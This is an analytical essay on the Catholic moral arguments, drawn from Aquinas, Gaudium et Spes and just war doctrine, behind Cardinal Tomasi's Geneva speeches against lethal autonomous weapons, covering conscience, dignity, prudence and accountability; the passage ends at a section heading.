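# The Catholic moral theology behind Silvano Tomasi's case against lethal autonomous weapons

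## Tomasi's statements and the Catholic teaching on war

Silvano Maria Tomasi is an Italian-born cardinal who represented the Holy See, the central government of the Catholic Church, at the United Nations in Geneva from 2003 to 2016. Towards the end of his posting, governments began to discuss lethal autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human decision. The talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty that restricts landmines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Tomasi opposed autonomous weapons from the first expert meeting. He argued that a machine should not decide to kill, even if it followed the laws of war, and that nobody would properly answer for it when it killed the wrong people. He also warned that once the large powers had built such machines, others would copy them.

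Tomasi's objections draw on Catholic arguments about war that go back to late antiquity. He was addressing diplomats and arms-control lawyers, and he seldom quoted those arguments. Readers who want the theology have to reconstruct much of it from other Catholic teaching, taking some care to separate what he said from what they have reconstructed.

### The Holy See's seat in Geneva

Tomasi earned a doctorate in sociology and became known as a scholar of migration before he became a papal diplomat. He was Permanent Observer in Geneva from 10 June 2003 to 13 February 2016, according to his official biography, the Holy See Press Office's *TOMASI Card. Silvano Maria, C.S*. Two months after he left, Pope Francis made him a member of the Pontifical Council for Justice and Peace, then the Vatican's office for social questions. In November 2020 Francis named him special delegate to the Order of Malta.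 Vatican News (2020) reported that he was to deal with the order's government over the reform of its constitution. He became a cardinal the same month.

The Holy See is an observer at the UN but a full party to the CCW, which is a separate treaty. Under a 2004 resolution, which the Holy See Mission to the UN reproduces in *The Status of the Holy See at the United Nations*, it may speak in the General Assembly, reply to others and circulate documents, but may not vote there or put forward candidates. The entry for the *Convention on prohibitions or restrictions on the use of certain conventional weapons* in the Dutch government's Treaty Database dates the Holy See's accession to 22 July 1997. (A declaration by the Holy See (2005) gives 16 June of that year; perhaps one is the date of the document and the other the date of its deposit.) Parties to the CCW take decisions by consensus, so the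 Holy See can, on paper, hold up a decision as effectively as a great power, but it cannot make anyone accept a ban.

When it joined the CCW, the Holy See said that it "intends to renew its encouragement to the International Community" to reduce the suffering that war causes. In the same declaration it called the treaty's revised landmine rules inadequate and asked for a total ban on anti-personnel mines. Tomasi's later request about autonomous weapons followed his mission's established practice. In November 2005, eight years before anyone raised that subject in the CCW, he had asked its members to suspend the use of sub-munitions, the small bombs that a cluster weapon scatters, while they studied whether the law could permit them.

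### Four speeches and two papers

The record on autonomous weapons is short. De La Rochefoucauld and Saldi, in *The Humanization of Robots and the Robotization of the Human Person*, a volume that the Caritas in Veritate Foundation published in 2017, reprint the May 2014 speech and both papers. In order of date, the texts are these:

- 14 November 2013, speech to the annual meeting of CCW parties. Tomasi (2013), in *Holy See Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons and Drones*, supported a mandate to start talks on autonomous weapons and then turned to the ethics of armed drones.
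- 13 May 2014, speech to the first informal meeting of experts. This was his first full statement of the case, and Vatican Radio's *Archbishop Tomasi* (2014) carries the text.
- 13 November 2014, speech to the next annual meeting. Tomasi (2014), in *Statement of the Holy See at the Meeting of the States Parties*, asked governments to renew the mandate and to keep an official record of the debate.
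- 16 April 2015, speech to the second meeting of experts. In the text that Vatican Radio published, he listed seven ethical concerns and asked for a prohibition on lethal robots that escape effective human control.
- 16 April 2015, paper by the mission, *The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems: Ethical Questions*. It gave delegates the longer argument behind that day's speech.
- 7 April 2016, working paper by the mission, *Elements Supporting the Prohibition of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*. Its purpose was to persuade governments to ban the weapons, with a CCW review conference due that December.

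Tomasi's 2013 speech was almost entirely about drones, and he later recalled it as dealing "exclusively" with them, but its first substantive paragraph is about autonomous weapons. There he objected that a pre-programmed system cannot make moral judgements over life and death, an objection he went on to develop. His remarks on drones also bear on his later case, because he was already asking who answers for a wrongful strike and whether low risk to one side makes war more attractive. Those drones still had human pilots, so some of his worries never depended on full autonomy.

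Archbishop Ivan Jurkovič presented the 2016 paper to the experts on 11 April, almost two months after his predecessor, Tomasi, had left office. The paper is therefore good evidence of the mission's views but weaker evidence of Tomasi's. The mission seems to have seen no break between the two men's tenures, since Jurkovič referred to "a position paper and a working paper" as the Holy See's existing contribution in a December 2016 speech published by Vatican Radio (2016).

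### What authority the texts carry

A Permanent Observer speaks to governments for the Holy See. His statements in that role are not teaching addressed to the Catholic faithful, so they do not by themselves establish what Catholics must believe about these weapons.

*Gaudium et Spes*, on the Church in the modern world, is a constitution of the Second Vatican Council. The world's bishops approved it, Paul VI promulgated it in December 1965, and it ranks near the top of Church documents in authority. Encyclicals are formal teaching letters from a pope. Canon law asks Catholics for a "religious submission" of mind and will to what a pope teaches on faith and morals, even when he does not define it infallibly. The Catechism is a compendium of Church teaching. John Paul II called it a "sure norm" for teaching the faith, but Joseph Ratzinger, who oversaw its drafting, explained that each doctrine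 in it keeps the authority it already had. A diplomatic speech or working paper has much less authority than any of these. Where it repeats binding teaching, those passages carry the authority of that teaching. Its own proposals are applications of the teaching, and a Catholic may dispute them.

The American bishops distinguished binding moral principles from prudential judgements in *The Challenge of Peace*, their 1983 pastoral letter on nuclear weapons. They treated the immunity of non-combatants as a universally binding principle, and their view on the first use of nuclear weapons as a prudential judgement on which people of good will might differ. By the same reasoning, a Catholic officer who thinks Tomasi's proposed ban unwise disagrees with a prudential judgement, while one who thinks it permissible to aim at civilians rejects a binding principle.

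Tomasi also had no more authoritative Church text on autonomous weapons to repeat. In her introduction to the Holy See's documents in the 2017 volume, Alice de La Rochefoucauld, the foundation's director, wrote that Catholic social teaching had not previously addressed these weapons. She added that its general principles answered most of the questions (the word after "general" is missing from the printed text, but little other than "principles" would fit). Her description of the position is fair but optimistic, because applying a general principle to a particular weapon still requires an argument.

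Popes have since begun to fill the gap. Three of the five footnotes in the statement reprinted in Catholic News World's *Vatican's UN Observer, Archbishop Balestrero, Calls for a Ban on Lethal A.I* (2024) cite Pope Francis's address to the G7 summit of 14 June 2024. That year the Holy See told the CCW that proper human control over the choices of AI programs is necessary because "human dignity itself depends on it", a papal statement that was not available to Tomasi.

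### How little theology the speeches contain

The published texts of the 2013 and 2014 speeches cite no pope or council and do not mention God. Tomasi speaks of compassion, moral reasoning, accountability and humanity, and a secular human rights lawyer could have said most of the same things.

In the April 2015 speech, Tomasi goes further. He names Aristotle and the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas as the source of a tradition about prudence, the virtue of applying general principles well to particular situations. He invokes the principle of double effect, which governs acts that have both good and bad results, and cites the Jewish philosopher Emmanuel Levinas on how coming face to face with another person awakens moral responsibility. The longer paper of the same date adds one papal reference, a footnote to John XXIII's encyclical *Pacem in Terris*. The 2016 paper quotes Paul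 VI's 1965 address to the United Nations and a line from Vatican II on trust between nations.

These are nearly all the explicit citations, and the selection is odd. Aquinas appears as an authority on practical judgement, but nobody cites his treatment of war or the Catechism's. The 2015 paper does draw a good deal on philosophy, and it resembles the essays that Dominique Lambert, a professor at the University of Namur in Belgium, wrote for the 2017 volume. Its call for "anthropological coherence" is close to Lambert's "principle of anthropological consistency". He may have helped draft the paper, or may simply have adopted the mission's language.

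Some of Tomasi's reticence is surely tactical. Catholic moral theology has long held that reason can reach many moral truths without revelation, and a diplomat who wants support from governments of every religion and none has good reason to argue without appealing to revelation. In *The Holy See's Position on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, the legal scholar Diego Mauri traces the position to the belief that even an enemy is a person whom God created in his own image. Mauri bases this on wider Catholic teaching and an address that Pope Francis gave to military chaplains in October 2015. His account of what lies behind Tomasi's words is plausible, but Tomasi did not state this belief in these speeches.

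### The just war tradition in brief

The just war tradition is the body of Christian thought on when war may be fought and how. Its best-known short statement is in Aquinas's *Summa Theologiae* (II-II, question 40), where he argues that waging war is not a sin if three conditions hold. A ruler with proper authority must order the war, since private persons can take their grievances to a court. There must be a just cause, which for Aquinas means that those attacked deserve it because of some fault. And those who fight must have a right intention, to advance good or avoid evil. He adds that even a war with a lawful ruler and a just cause can be made wrong by a wicked intention, such as cruelty or a lust for domination.

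The Catechism (paragraph 2309) is narrower. It speaks of defence by military force, where Aquinas had allowed for the punishment of wrongdoing, and it requires all of the following at once:

- the damage that the aggressor inflicts must be lasting, grave and certain;
- all other means of ending it must have proved impractical or ineffective;
- there must be serious prospects of success;
- the use of arms must not produce evils graver than the evil to be eliminated, a condition on which the power of modern weapons weighs heavily.

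The judgement on whether a given case meets these conditions belongs to those responsible for the common good, which in practice means governments.

All of this concerns the decision to go to war (*jus ad bellum*). Right conduct during the war (*jus in bello*) is a separate matter. A country with a right to defend itself can still fight criminally, and a soldier on the aggressor's side can still spare prisoners. *Gaudium et Spes* (section 79) affirms a government's right to legitimate defence after peaceful means have failed, but denies that the outbreak of war means "all is fair between the warring parties". Mauri notes that the Holy See likewise holds both sides to the laws of war, whoever is in the right.

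Two rules of conduct, distinction and proportionality, recur in discussions of autonomous weapons. Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians and military targets from civilian property, and to aim only at combatants and military targets. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Both rules are part of Catholic moral tradition and of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a treaty the Holy See joined in 1985.

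Suppose a commander wants to destroy an ammunition store beside a block of flats. Distinction permits the strike if the store is a military target and the commander aims at it. Under proportionality, the commander must also weigh how many residents will probably die against how much losing the store would harm the enemy's campaign, and no formula converts one into the other. (The legal rule applies to each attack, whereas the Catechism's last condition uses the same word about the war as a whole.) The 2016 paper assumes, for argument's sake, that a machine might learn to distinguish correctly, but denies that it could manage proportionality, which calls for careful judgement about things nobody can quantify.

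The tradition also has a precedent for condemning a particular weapon, since the Second Lateran Council banned the crossbow in 1139. Mauri attributes the ban partly to the scandal of peasants shooting knights. Tomasi mentioned crossbows in May 2014, but only as an early example of a military invention whose advantage did not last.

### Why obeying the law is not enough

Most governments started from international humanitarian law, the treaty and customary law on conduct in war. Tomasi accepted it as a minimum. He told the experts in 2014 that autonomous weapons must pass legal review like any others, and that respect for the law "is not optional". He then said that these weapons have a "huge deficit" that obeying the law could not correct.

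In that speech, Tomasi moved between two claims without marking the difference. The first is that machines cannot comply, because compliance takes human qualities that they lack. The second is that programming a weapon to respect distinction and proportionality, "even if possible, is not sufficient", because no human being would be meaningfully involved in the decision to kill. The first claim depends on the limits of technology, and Mauri points out that any objection of that sort fails once machines perform as well as soldiers. A permanent ban therefore has to rest on the second claim, which would still apply if the machines improved.

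In 2015 Tomasi said more directly that humanitarian law is necessary but "certainly not sufficient", because handing human decisions to machines raises questions about ethics and about what a human being is. He also remarked that people have sometimes used just war theory to justify immoral conflicts. This is a loose argument, because just war theory is a moral doctrine, largely about whether to fight, and we can infer little from its abuse about a body of law on how to fight. On the most charitable reading, he meant that someone acting in bad faith can meet any list of conditions on paper.

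In a better example, the mission's paper of the same day asked delegates to imagine a robotic weapon that satisfies distinction, proportionality and military usefulness, and that hovers permanently over a town, able to pick a target at any moment. It compared the effect on the people below to that of the German Stuka dive-bomber's siren and the V-1 flying bomb's drone in the Second World War. The law forbids attacks whose primary purpose is to terrorise civilians, but it gives much less protection when terror is a by-product, so the weapon could be lawful and still do them serious harm. The paper also warned of a "robotized sword of Damocles" over a defeated population after the fighting ends, and of robotic spying that would ruin the trust on which a lasting peace depends.

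Aquinas taught that human law forbids only the more serious wrongs, those that most people can abstain from, although neither Tomasi nor his mission cites this teaching. The Holy See took a similar view of the laws of war when it joined the Additional Protocols in 1985. It welcomed them for reducing suffering and declared that the ultimate goal was the abolition of war.

Defenders of autonomous weapons reply that existing law already covers these weapons and leaves no gap for ethics to fill. Mauri agrees with them on one point, that no rule obliges a human soldier to spare a lawful target out of pity. The loss of that possibility therefore has, in his words, "at best a moral relevance, but not a legal one". He looks to the Martens Clause to connect the moral objection to law. The clause, first adopted in 1899 and repeated in the preamble of the CCW, keeps combatants and civilians under the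 protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" in cases that treaties do not cover. If those phrases have legal force, Tomasi's moral objection is also a legal one. Lawyers disagree about whether they do, and most of those who invoke the clause against autonomous weapons use it as a reason to write a new treaty. According to Mauri, the Holy See first alluded to the clause in these talks in April 2018, two years after Tomasi had left Geneva.

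## The machine that obeys the laws of war: conscience and dignity

In May 2014 Tomasi told the experts in Geneva that "the fundamental question" was whether a machine could "truly replace humans in decisions over life and death" if it were programmed so well that its battlefield decisions complied with humanitarian law. In the text that Vatican Radio published, he answered that it could not.

He conceded a good deal to his opponents by asking the question in this form. A machine that obeys the laws of war is harder to condemn than one that shoots prisoners, which existing law already prohibits. Another speaker at the same meeting had been trying to build a law-abiding machine.

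### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, designed software he called an "ethical governor", after the device that stops a steam engine from running too fast. Tomasi used the phrase in his speech without naming Arkin. The UN's disarmament office published Arkin's own summary in *Perspectives on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (UNODA 2017).

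The governor sits between the weapon and the software that proposes attacks. It blocks any attack that would violate one of its prohibitions, which programmers derive from humanitarian law and the rules of engagement (a force's standing orders on when it may shoot). It also blocks an attack on a lawful target unless a human commander has laid down an obligation to carry it out.

Arkin claims that such robots might one day obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. He does not think that they have morals, and he doubts that machines will be moral agents any time soon. By "autonomy" he means only that people have delegated a decision to a machine they programmed beforehand. A robot need not protect itself, so when it is unsure of a target it can wait, and if necessary let the enemy destroy it. It has no fear or anger to cloud its judgement. It can also avoid "scenario fulfilment", fitting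 new information to what one already expects, which some blame in part for the USS *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Arkin adds that a robot in a mixed unit could report crimes by the soldiers beside it, and that its presence might prevent some.

The record of human soldiers helps his case. When the US Army surveyed soldiers and marines in Iraq in 2006, fewer than half agreed that they should treat all non-combatants with dignity and respect. About one in ten admitted to mistreating civilians or needlessly damaging their property.

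Arkin acknowledged the obstacles, writing in 2017 that battlefield use was probably a decade or two away. He explained that ethical rules are abstract, that the meaning of their terms changes with context, and that they often conflict, with no agreed way to decide between them. Tomasi's mission would have accepted all of these points, but the two sides disagreed about whether engineers could solve the problems.

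### Two answers, one of them to the question

In his speech, Tomasi argued that machines cannot comply with the laws of war and that compliance would not be enough. Only the second argument addresses his question, which assumed a compliant machine, and would still hold if better technology made compliance possible.

Lawyers have a version of the second answer. Neil Davison of the International Committee of the Red Cross, writing in the collection UNODA published, pointed out that the rules on attacks bind the people who plan, decide on and carry them out, and that nobody can transfer these duties to a computer program. On this view, only the people who use a weapon can comply with the law, and they do so by using it properly.

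Davison's conclusion is milder than Tomasi's, however. Davison worries about weapons that prevent commanders from making the legal judgements themselves, for instance by searching a wide area for a long time without contact with the commander. He might be satisfied if the commander knew the place, the time and the likely targets. Tomasi needs a reason from outside the law to show why even that commander has not done enough.

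### The human act, conscience and dignity

Tomasi never explained the reason in theological terms. The steps below reconstruct it from Catholic texts that he did not cite in these speeches, though his mission sometimes used similar language.

Aquinas begins the moral part of the *Summa Theologiae* (I-II, question 1) by asking which of the things people do count as properly human acts. A human act comes from a deliberate will, meaning that the person understands what he is doing and controls whether he does it. A man who absentmindedly scratches his beard is not performing a human act in this sense. Things without reason reach an end only because someone directs them to it. Aquinas's example is an arrow that an archer sends to its target.

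On this account an autonomous weapon performs no human act, however clever its software. The only human act is that of the person who sends it, and we have to ask what that person understood and willed. An officer who releases a machine to attack whatever matches a description has willed a kind of killing, but he has not deliberated about the particular person it attacks. The mission's 2015 paper, which de La Rochefoucauld and Saldi reprint, comes close to this point when it warns that delegation leads to acts that are literally "senseless". Later diplomats came closer. In December 2021 Monsignor John Putzer told the CCW that such weapons could never "understand" the meaning of their actions (Zengarini 2021, *Holy See urges international agreement on killer robots*). Archbishop Ettore Balestrero called machines "objects and not subjects", which cannot truly decide (Merlo 2024, *Holy See urges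 ethical oversight of lethal autonomous weapons*).

In Catholic teaching, conscience is the judgement of reason by which a person recognises whether a particular act is right or wrong. *Gaudium et Spes* (section 16) describes a law that people find within themselves but did not write, and says that "to obey it is the very dignity of man". It also teaches that a conscience can err through ignorance without losing its dignity. That dignity therefore does not depend on accuracy, and a machine would not acquire a conscience by making fewer mistakes.

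In 2015 Tomasi's mission feared that robots would devise tactics that "the human conscience or will would not truly have ratified", but it did not cite the Council on conscience. In 2025 two Vatican departments quoted section 16 of the Council's *Gaudium et Spes* in *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on artificial intelligence that Pope Francis approved. They taught that a human being, unlike a machine, is a moral agent, able to follow conscience and to discern with prudence. The note gives this step in the argument much more authority than a diplomat's speech could.

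Conscience matters most when orders are criminal. *Gaudium et Spes* (section 79) condemns the methodical extermination of a people and holds that "blind obedience cannot excuse" those who carry out such commands. It praises the courage of those who openly resist them. If machines do the killing, there is no soldier at the point of attack who can refuse.

Arkin can reply that his governor would block an order to shell a hospital every time, and that soldiers have often obeyed such orders. But those who give the orders also control the software. A government planning a massacre can delete a prohibition in an afternoon, whereas it has to persuade, frighten or replace its troops. This is the most practical step in the argument, and accepting it doesn't require Catholic beliefs.

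The last step in the argument concerns human dignity, the worth that every person has as a person, which Catholic teaching grounds in creation in God's image. Tomasi's May 2014 speech does not contain the word "dignity", but later texts apply it to both the person who decides and the person who dies. Those who hand over a decision to kill give up the exercise of conscience, in which the Council located their own dignity, and the people killed die without anyone having considered them as persons. Two members of the mission wrote in the editorial to the 2017 volume that, for a machine, a human person is "only a set of numbers".

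The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* teaches that a person's dignity remains intact in all circumstances, so a machine cannot take it away from its victim. The wrong must be that the people who sent the machine failed to respect the dignity the victim still has.

### Prudence and a possible surrender

The 2015 paper used "prudence" for Aquinas's virtue of practical judgement, which people acquire through experience and a capacity for interpretation. (The printed text says this interpretation "can be identified" with deduction, but the argument plainly requires "cannot".) A rule needs interpretation because those who apply it must work out what it is for, and then which features of the people in front of them are relevant to it.

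The mission took as its model the judge, who has to classify facts, fill gaps in the law, settle conflicts between rules and interpret vague terms. Formal logic cannot perform these tasks. A judge must sometimes even break the letter of a rule to preserve its spirit, and the mission asked how anyone could program a system to break its own rules.

The paper gives no example of this, but Aquinas gives a military one (I-II, question 96). A besieged city has a law that the gates must stay shut, but some of its defenders are outside, pursued by the enemy. The guards should open the gates, because the law exists to preserve the city.

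Suppose a fighter comes out of a ruined house with a rifle in one hand and the other hand raised. The First Additional Protocol forbids an attack on someone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender and does nothing hostile. The fighter's intention seems unclear because he still has the rifle, but he may be afraid that any sudden movement will get him shot, or that his own side will shoot him if he drops it. A prudent soldier takes cover, shouts, watches how the fighter holds the rifle, and remembers whether the fighter's unit has faked a surrender before.

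A machine could do some of this, and Arkin's robot would have a real advantage because it can wait. Its software might estimate a 70 per cent probability that the fighter is surrendering. But someone must already have decided how high that probability has to be before the weapon holds its fire. That person made the decision months earlier, in an office, for every such fighter at once, so the judgement, even if good, was not about this particular man.

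If prudence is only a skill, it gives no reason to object to a machine that recognises surrenders more reliably than soldiers do. In the same UNODA collection, the security analyst Paul Scharre observed that soldiers can serve their commander's intent by departing from their instructions, and he recalled Vasili Arkhipov, the Soviet officer who refused to authorise a nuclear torpedo in 1962. But Scharre's claim that machines cannot grasp intent covered only the technology of the time.

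Aquinas offers a stronger argument, which the Holy See's mission did not use. He distinguishes prudence from craft (Summa Theologiae I-II, question 57): a craftsman needs only to make the thing well, whereas a prudent person must also want what is good. By that standard, the robot may have the craft of recognising surrender but lacks prudence.

The 2015 paper also makes two demands that no machine could meet at once. The mission objected that machines cannot break their own rules for good reasons, but elsewhere it called any weapon immoral if people cannot completely control its behaviour. People cannot completely control soldiers either, and the mission seems to count that in the soldiers' favour.

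### Compassion and the face of the other

Besides its argument about judgement, the mission appealed to feeling, drawing on Levinas's account of the face-to-face encounter. The 2015 paper names none of his books, but the idea is central to *Totality and Infinity* (1961), where Levinas argues that we encounter the prohibition on murder in another person's face, before any rule.

In his essay on the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell described having an enemy soldier in his sights as the man ran along a trench, holding up his trousers with both hands. The shot would have been lawful, but Orwell did not fire, because such a man is "visibly a fellow-creature, similar to yourself". In the mission's view, armies that remove people from the battlefield also remove such moments, along with occasions for dialogue and reconciliation. The mission compared armed machines to psychopaths, who are insensitive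 to signs of suffering.

The mission argued that a robot programmed to detect distress and respond to it would still lack empathy, because empathy means being "profoundly touched oneself by the misery of the other", which is more than reacting to signs on a face. The Vatican took the same view in *Antiqua et Nova*, citing the philosopher Edith Stein's study of empathy. A programmed robot might still have spared Orwell's soldier, but it could not have seen him as a fellow creature.

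The appeal to Levinas is too broad an argument for this particular ban. Artillery crews and bomber pilots seldom see their victims' faces, and a drone pilot watching a screen may see more of the victim than they do. Tomasi had also criticised drones, so he was at least consistent. Taken strictly, though, Levinas's thought is an argument against all killing, and it does not explain why human control would make killing acceptable.

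Tomasi also claimed in 2014 that "studies of soldiers' experiences" support an innate human aversion to taking life, but he named no studies. The best-known source for the idea is S. L. A. Marshall, a US Army historian who wrote in *Men Against Fire* (1947) that no more than about a quarter of American infantrymen fired their weapons in a typical action. Dave Grossman, a former army officer, made the figure famous in *On Killing* (1995). The figure is doubtful. The historian Roger Spiller examined Marshall's papers in 1988 and found no sign that Marshall had ever gathered the statistics.

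There is better evidence for the weaker claim that people seem to recoil from hurting others at close quarters. Fiery Cushman and colleagues (2012) found that volunteers had a stronger bodily stress response when they performed pretend violence, such as hitting a false leg with a hammer, than when they watched someone else do it. It is less clear how far this aversion restrains a soldier in battle. Grossman himself holds that modern training has largely overcome the reluctance to fire. If he is right, armies have already removed much of the safeguard that Tomasi wanted to keep.

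Arkin stresses that feeling can also make soldiers cruel. In its 2015 paper, the mission conceded that vengeful soldiers commit terrible abuses, but called it "demonstrable" that soldiers seriously trained in the law, and sensitive to human values, can reduce the barbarity of war. The mission did not demonstrate this, and it compared the machine with a very good soldier, whereas Arkin compares it with the soldiers armies actually send.

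A better reply from the mission would have been that most of what Arkin promises does not require the machine to decide. Engineers could fit his governor to a weapon that a soldier fires, so that the software could block unlawful shots but not fire on its own. This would prevent many crimes of panic and revenge while leaving each decision to kill to a person. It would not help where communications fail or events move too fast for anyone to intervene, which are among the main military reasons for wanting autonomy.

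### Philosophers on dignity and moral judgement

Some philosophers doubt that dignity is the right objection. Dieter Birnbacher, in *Are Autonomous Weapons Systems a Threat to Human Dignity?* (2016), complained that people use the concept too loosely. He argued that it is hard to see what difference it makes to the victim whether the aircraft that fired the missile had a crew. A Catholic can answer that how someone treats a person may be wrong regardless of what that person experiences.

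Amanda Sharkey's criticism is harder to answer. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems, Killer Robots and Human Dignity* (2019), she accepted that these weapons offend against dignity in several senses, but found that other weapons do too, and advised opponents of autonomous weapons not to rely on dignity alone. A gunner who shells a map square, like an autonomous weapon, has not considered anyone as a person. The Holy See took the dignity argument as far as a total ban on anti-personnel mines, but it has not asked for one on artillery. One can reply that the gunner at least chooses the place and moment of the attack, but this is a difference of degree, and Aquinas's account of the human act does not establish how much choice is enough.

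Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser defended an argument much closer to Tomasi's, but without any theology, in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015). They argued first that robots cannot replicate moral judgement because nobody can reduce it to a list of rules. They then argued that even a robot whose decisions matched the best human ones would still fall short, because it could not act for the right reasons. They compared such a robot to a sociopath in uniform who kills only lawful targets. He breaks no rule, but it does not trouble him that his victims are human beings, and most of us would rather not send him to war.

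The comparison is sound, but it shows only that something is wrong with sending him. If he reliably killed far fewer civilians than his comrades, many people would send him anyway. Tomasi needs the stronger premise that a person must always make the decision, whatever the results. He asserted this without arguing for it. So did Christof Heyns, the South African lawyer who reported on these weapons to the UN Human Rights Council in 2013 and called it an underlying assumption of most moral codes.

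In 2021 the mission outlined a reason, telling the experts that "the end does not justify the means used to achieve it", according to Catholic News Service's *Vatican* (2021). Catholic teaching holds that some acts are wrong however much good they do. But neither Tomasi nor the mission showed that using an autonomous weapon that complies with the laws of war is one of them, and this is the weakest point in the case.

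### "More than a collection of algorithms"

Tomasi called the human qualities that a decision to kill requires "neither replaceable nor programmable". In 2014, "programmable" suggested rules written by programmers. The 2015 paper also considered machines that learn, but doubted that anyone could fix the criteria by which they should choose which experiences to remember. Engineers have since avoided this problem by training large networks on enormous numbers of examples, from which the networks learn patterns that nobody specified.

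Some of these systems now discuss moral questions fluently, and can explain why Aquinas's guards should open the gates. Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) found that Americans rated ethical advice from GPT-4o, released by OpenAI in 2024, slightly higher than advice from the *New York Times* ethics columnist. Giving good written advice is very different from recognising a surrender through smoke. But the objection that moral judgement is "not programmable" is now much weaker, because engineers no longer have to write that judgement down as rules, which may be impossible. It is becoming harder to claim that machines cannot reach sound moral verdicts. The remaining objection is that a machine's verdict, right or wrong, is nobody's act of conscience.

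In his May 2014 speech, Tomasi said that human moral reasoning is "more than simply a collection of algorithms", a sentence the Holy See has returned to repeatedly. In 2021 his mission changed the phrase to "a complex collection of algorithms" and added that the capacity for moral reasoning "cannot be replaced by, or programmed into, a machine", according to the National Catholic Register's *Vatican Again Calls for a Moratorium on Killer Robots* (2024). In *Artificial Intelligence and Peace*, his message for 1 January 2024, Francis (2023) kept "a complex collection of algorithms" but wrote that the capacity "cannot be reduced to programming a machine", which remains a machine however "intelligent" it may be.

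Francis (2024) did not repeat the sentence about algorithms in *An exciting and fearsome tool*, his speech to the G7 that June. He distinguished instead between a choice, which a machine can make from criteria or statistics, and a decision, which takes practical wisdom and belongs to the human heart. Two months later, Balestrero (2024) made a stronger claim about algorithms in *Statement of H.E. Ettore Balestrero*, telling the experts that the human capacity "cannot be replicated by any set of algorithms, no matter how complex".

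These versions do not all make the same claim. Tomasi's sentence describes human reasoning, and it could be true even if a machine reached all the same verdicts. Balestrero's sentence rules out replication permanently. If he meant that machines could never reach the same verdicts, he was making a prediction about technology, and similar predictions have proved wrong.

*Antiqua et Nova* is more careful. Its paragraph on autonomous weapons quotes Francis on the "unique human capacity for moral judgment" but omits his clause about algorithms. Elsewhere it says that AI "cannot currently replicate moral discernment", and "currently" allows for a change that Tomasi had ruled out. The footnotes are firmer. They say that human thought by its very nature "eludes programming" and that even a future machine that appeared truly intelligent would remain "functional in nature". The Vatican seems to accept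 that machines may someday perform much better, but to deny that any performance would make them moral agents.

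## The machine that kills civilians: intention and responsibility

Suppose an army brigade is losing soldiers to mortars hidden in a town. Its commander has an operator launch a lethal autonomous weapon, a small armed aircraft that will circle over two square kilometres of streets for three hours and destroy any mortar crew it finds. After forty minutes the enemy jams the radio link. Ten minutes later the aircraft attacks a house where a family is fitting a stovepipe on the flat roof, killing five people. There is no mortar at the house, and nobody chose to attack the family.

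Tomasi's argument about conscience applied even to a machine that never makes such a mistake, but his argument about responsibility starts from the mistake and concerns who must answer for the five deaths.

### What each person knew, intended and could have prevented

The commander intended to kill mortar crews. He knew that families still lived in the town and that the weapon sometimes misidentified objects. He could have given it a smaller area, or had it set to hold fire if the link failed. The operator meant to carry out an order that looked lawful. She understood the controls but not how the software recognised a mortar. She could have called the aircraft back while the link lasted, though she had no reason to.

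Two years earlier, the programmer had trained the software mostly on pictures of mortars in open country. He wanted it to hit only mortars, but he could have collected pictures of rooftops too. The manufacturer's managers wanted to sell a weapon that worked. They had seen the test results and put a warning about built-up areas deep in the manual, when they could have refused to sell the weapon for use in towns. A state has no mind of its own, but its officials had carried out the legal review that the First Additional Protocol requires for new weapons, and they could have restricted where the army used this one.

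The people on the list did not intend the deaths, but each could have made them less likely. How much blame each deserves depends on the details. If tests had shown that the software mistook pipes for mortars once in every fifty sightings, and the commander knew this, he was reckless and is to blame. If the tests had gone extremely well, shelling the town would have killed more people, and nobody could have expected this error, then possibly nobody did anything wrong. Philosophers have mostly argued about the careful commander, though there will probably be many careless ones in real wars.

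### From a vacuum to an excuse

In November 2013 Tomasi asked who bears responsibility for violations when someone pilots an armed drone from thousands of miles away. He thought pre-programmed machines made the answer even less clear because they took over more steps of an attack. He also asked how anyone could verify that a strike was lawful when vital data about it stayed secret.

In his May 2014 statement, as published by Vatican Radio, Tomasi said that delegating lethal decisions creates an "accountability vacuum", which makes it impossible to hold anyone "sufficiently accountable". The word "sufficiently" leaves room for partial accountability, but he did not explain how much would be enough.

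In his April 2015 speech, also published by Vatican Radio, Tomasi instead claims that responsibility "would clearly be incumbent" on the authority that put the machine into action. But this authority can always blame a malfunction, such as a bug, a design fault or scrambled communications, and the resulting impunity could encourage armies to use the weapons. The commander in the example could blame scrambled communications, since the enemy jammed the link.

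In the volume edited by de La Rochefoucauld and Saldi, Dominique Lambert described how the excuse might work in court. Because the technology is complex, a defendant can keep asking for expert reports and drag out the trial until the people truly responsible escape conviction. Some commanders might choose an autonomous weapon to have the excuse. But Lambert insisted that cutting the physical contact between attacker and weapon "in no way removes responsibility". The mission did not hold this view consistently. A year later Jurkovič warned the experts of "a total lack of accountability", although he had just spoken of strategies for "diluting or concealing" it.

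The 2015 claim is much easier to believe than the 2014 one, but it is a weaker reason for a ban. If responsibility is merely easy to hide, governments could try to make it harder to hide. Officials also escape blame when the weapons aren't autonomous. In August 2021 an American drone crew in Kabul mistook an aid worker's car for a bomber's and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. People made every decision in that attack, and the Pentagon punished nobody.

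Machines could even help investigators. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from DKI APCSS, an American defence institute in Hawaii, argues that a system can record what information it used and which options it rejected far more objectively than a soldier could remember them. An investigator could then learn whether the commander had seen a warning about pipes. But *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) points out that a state could keep all the evidence that international law requires and disclose none of it to its own citizens. Better records therefore don't settle Tomasi's 2013 question about secret data.

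### "Whoever acts through another"

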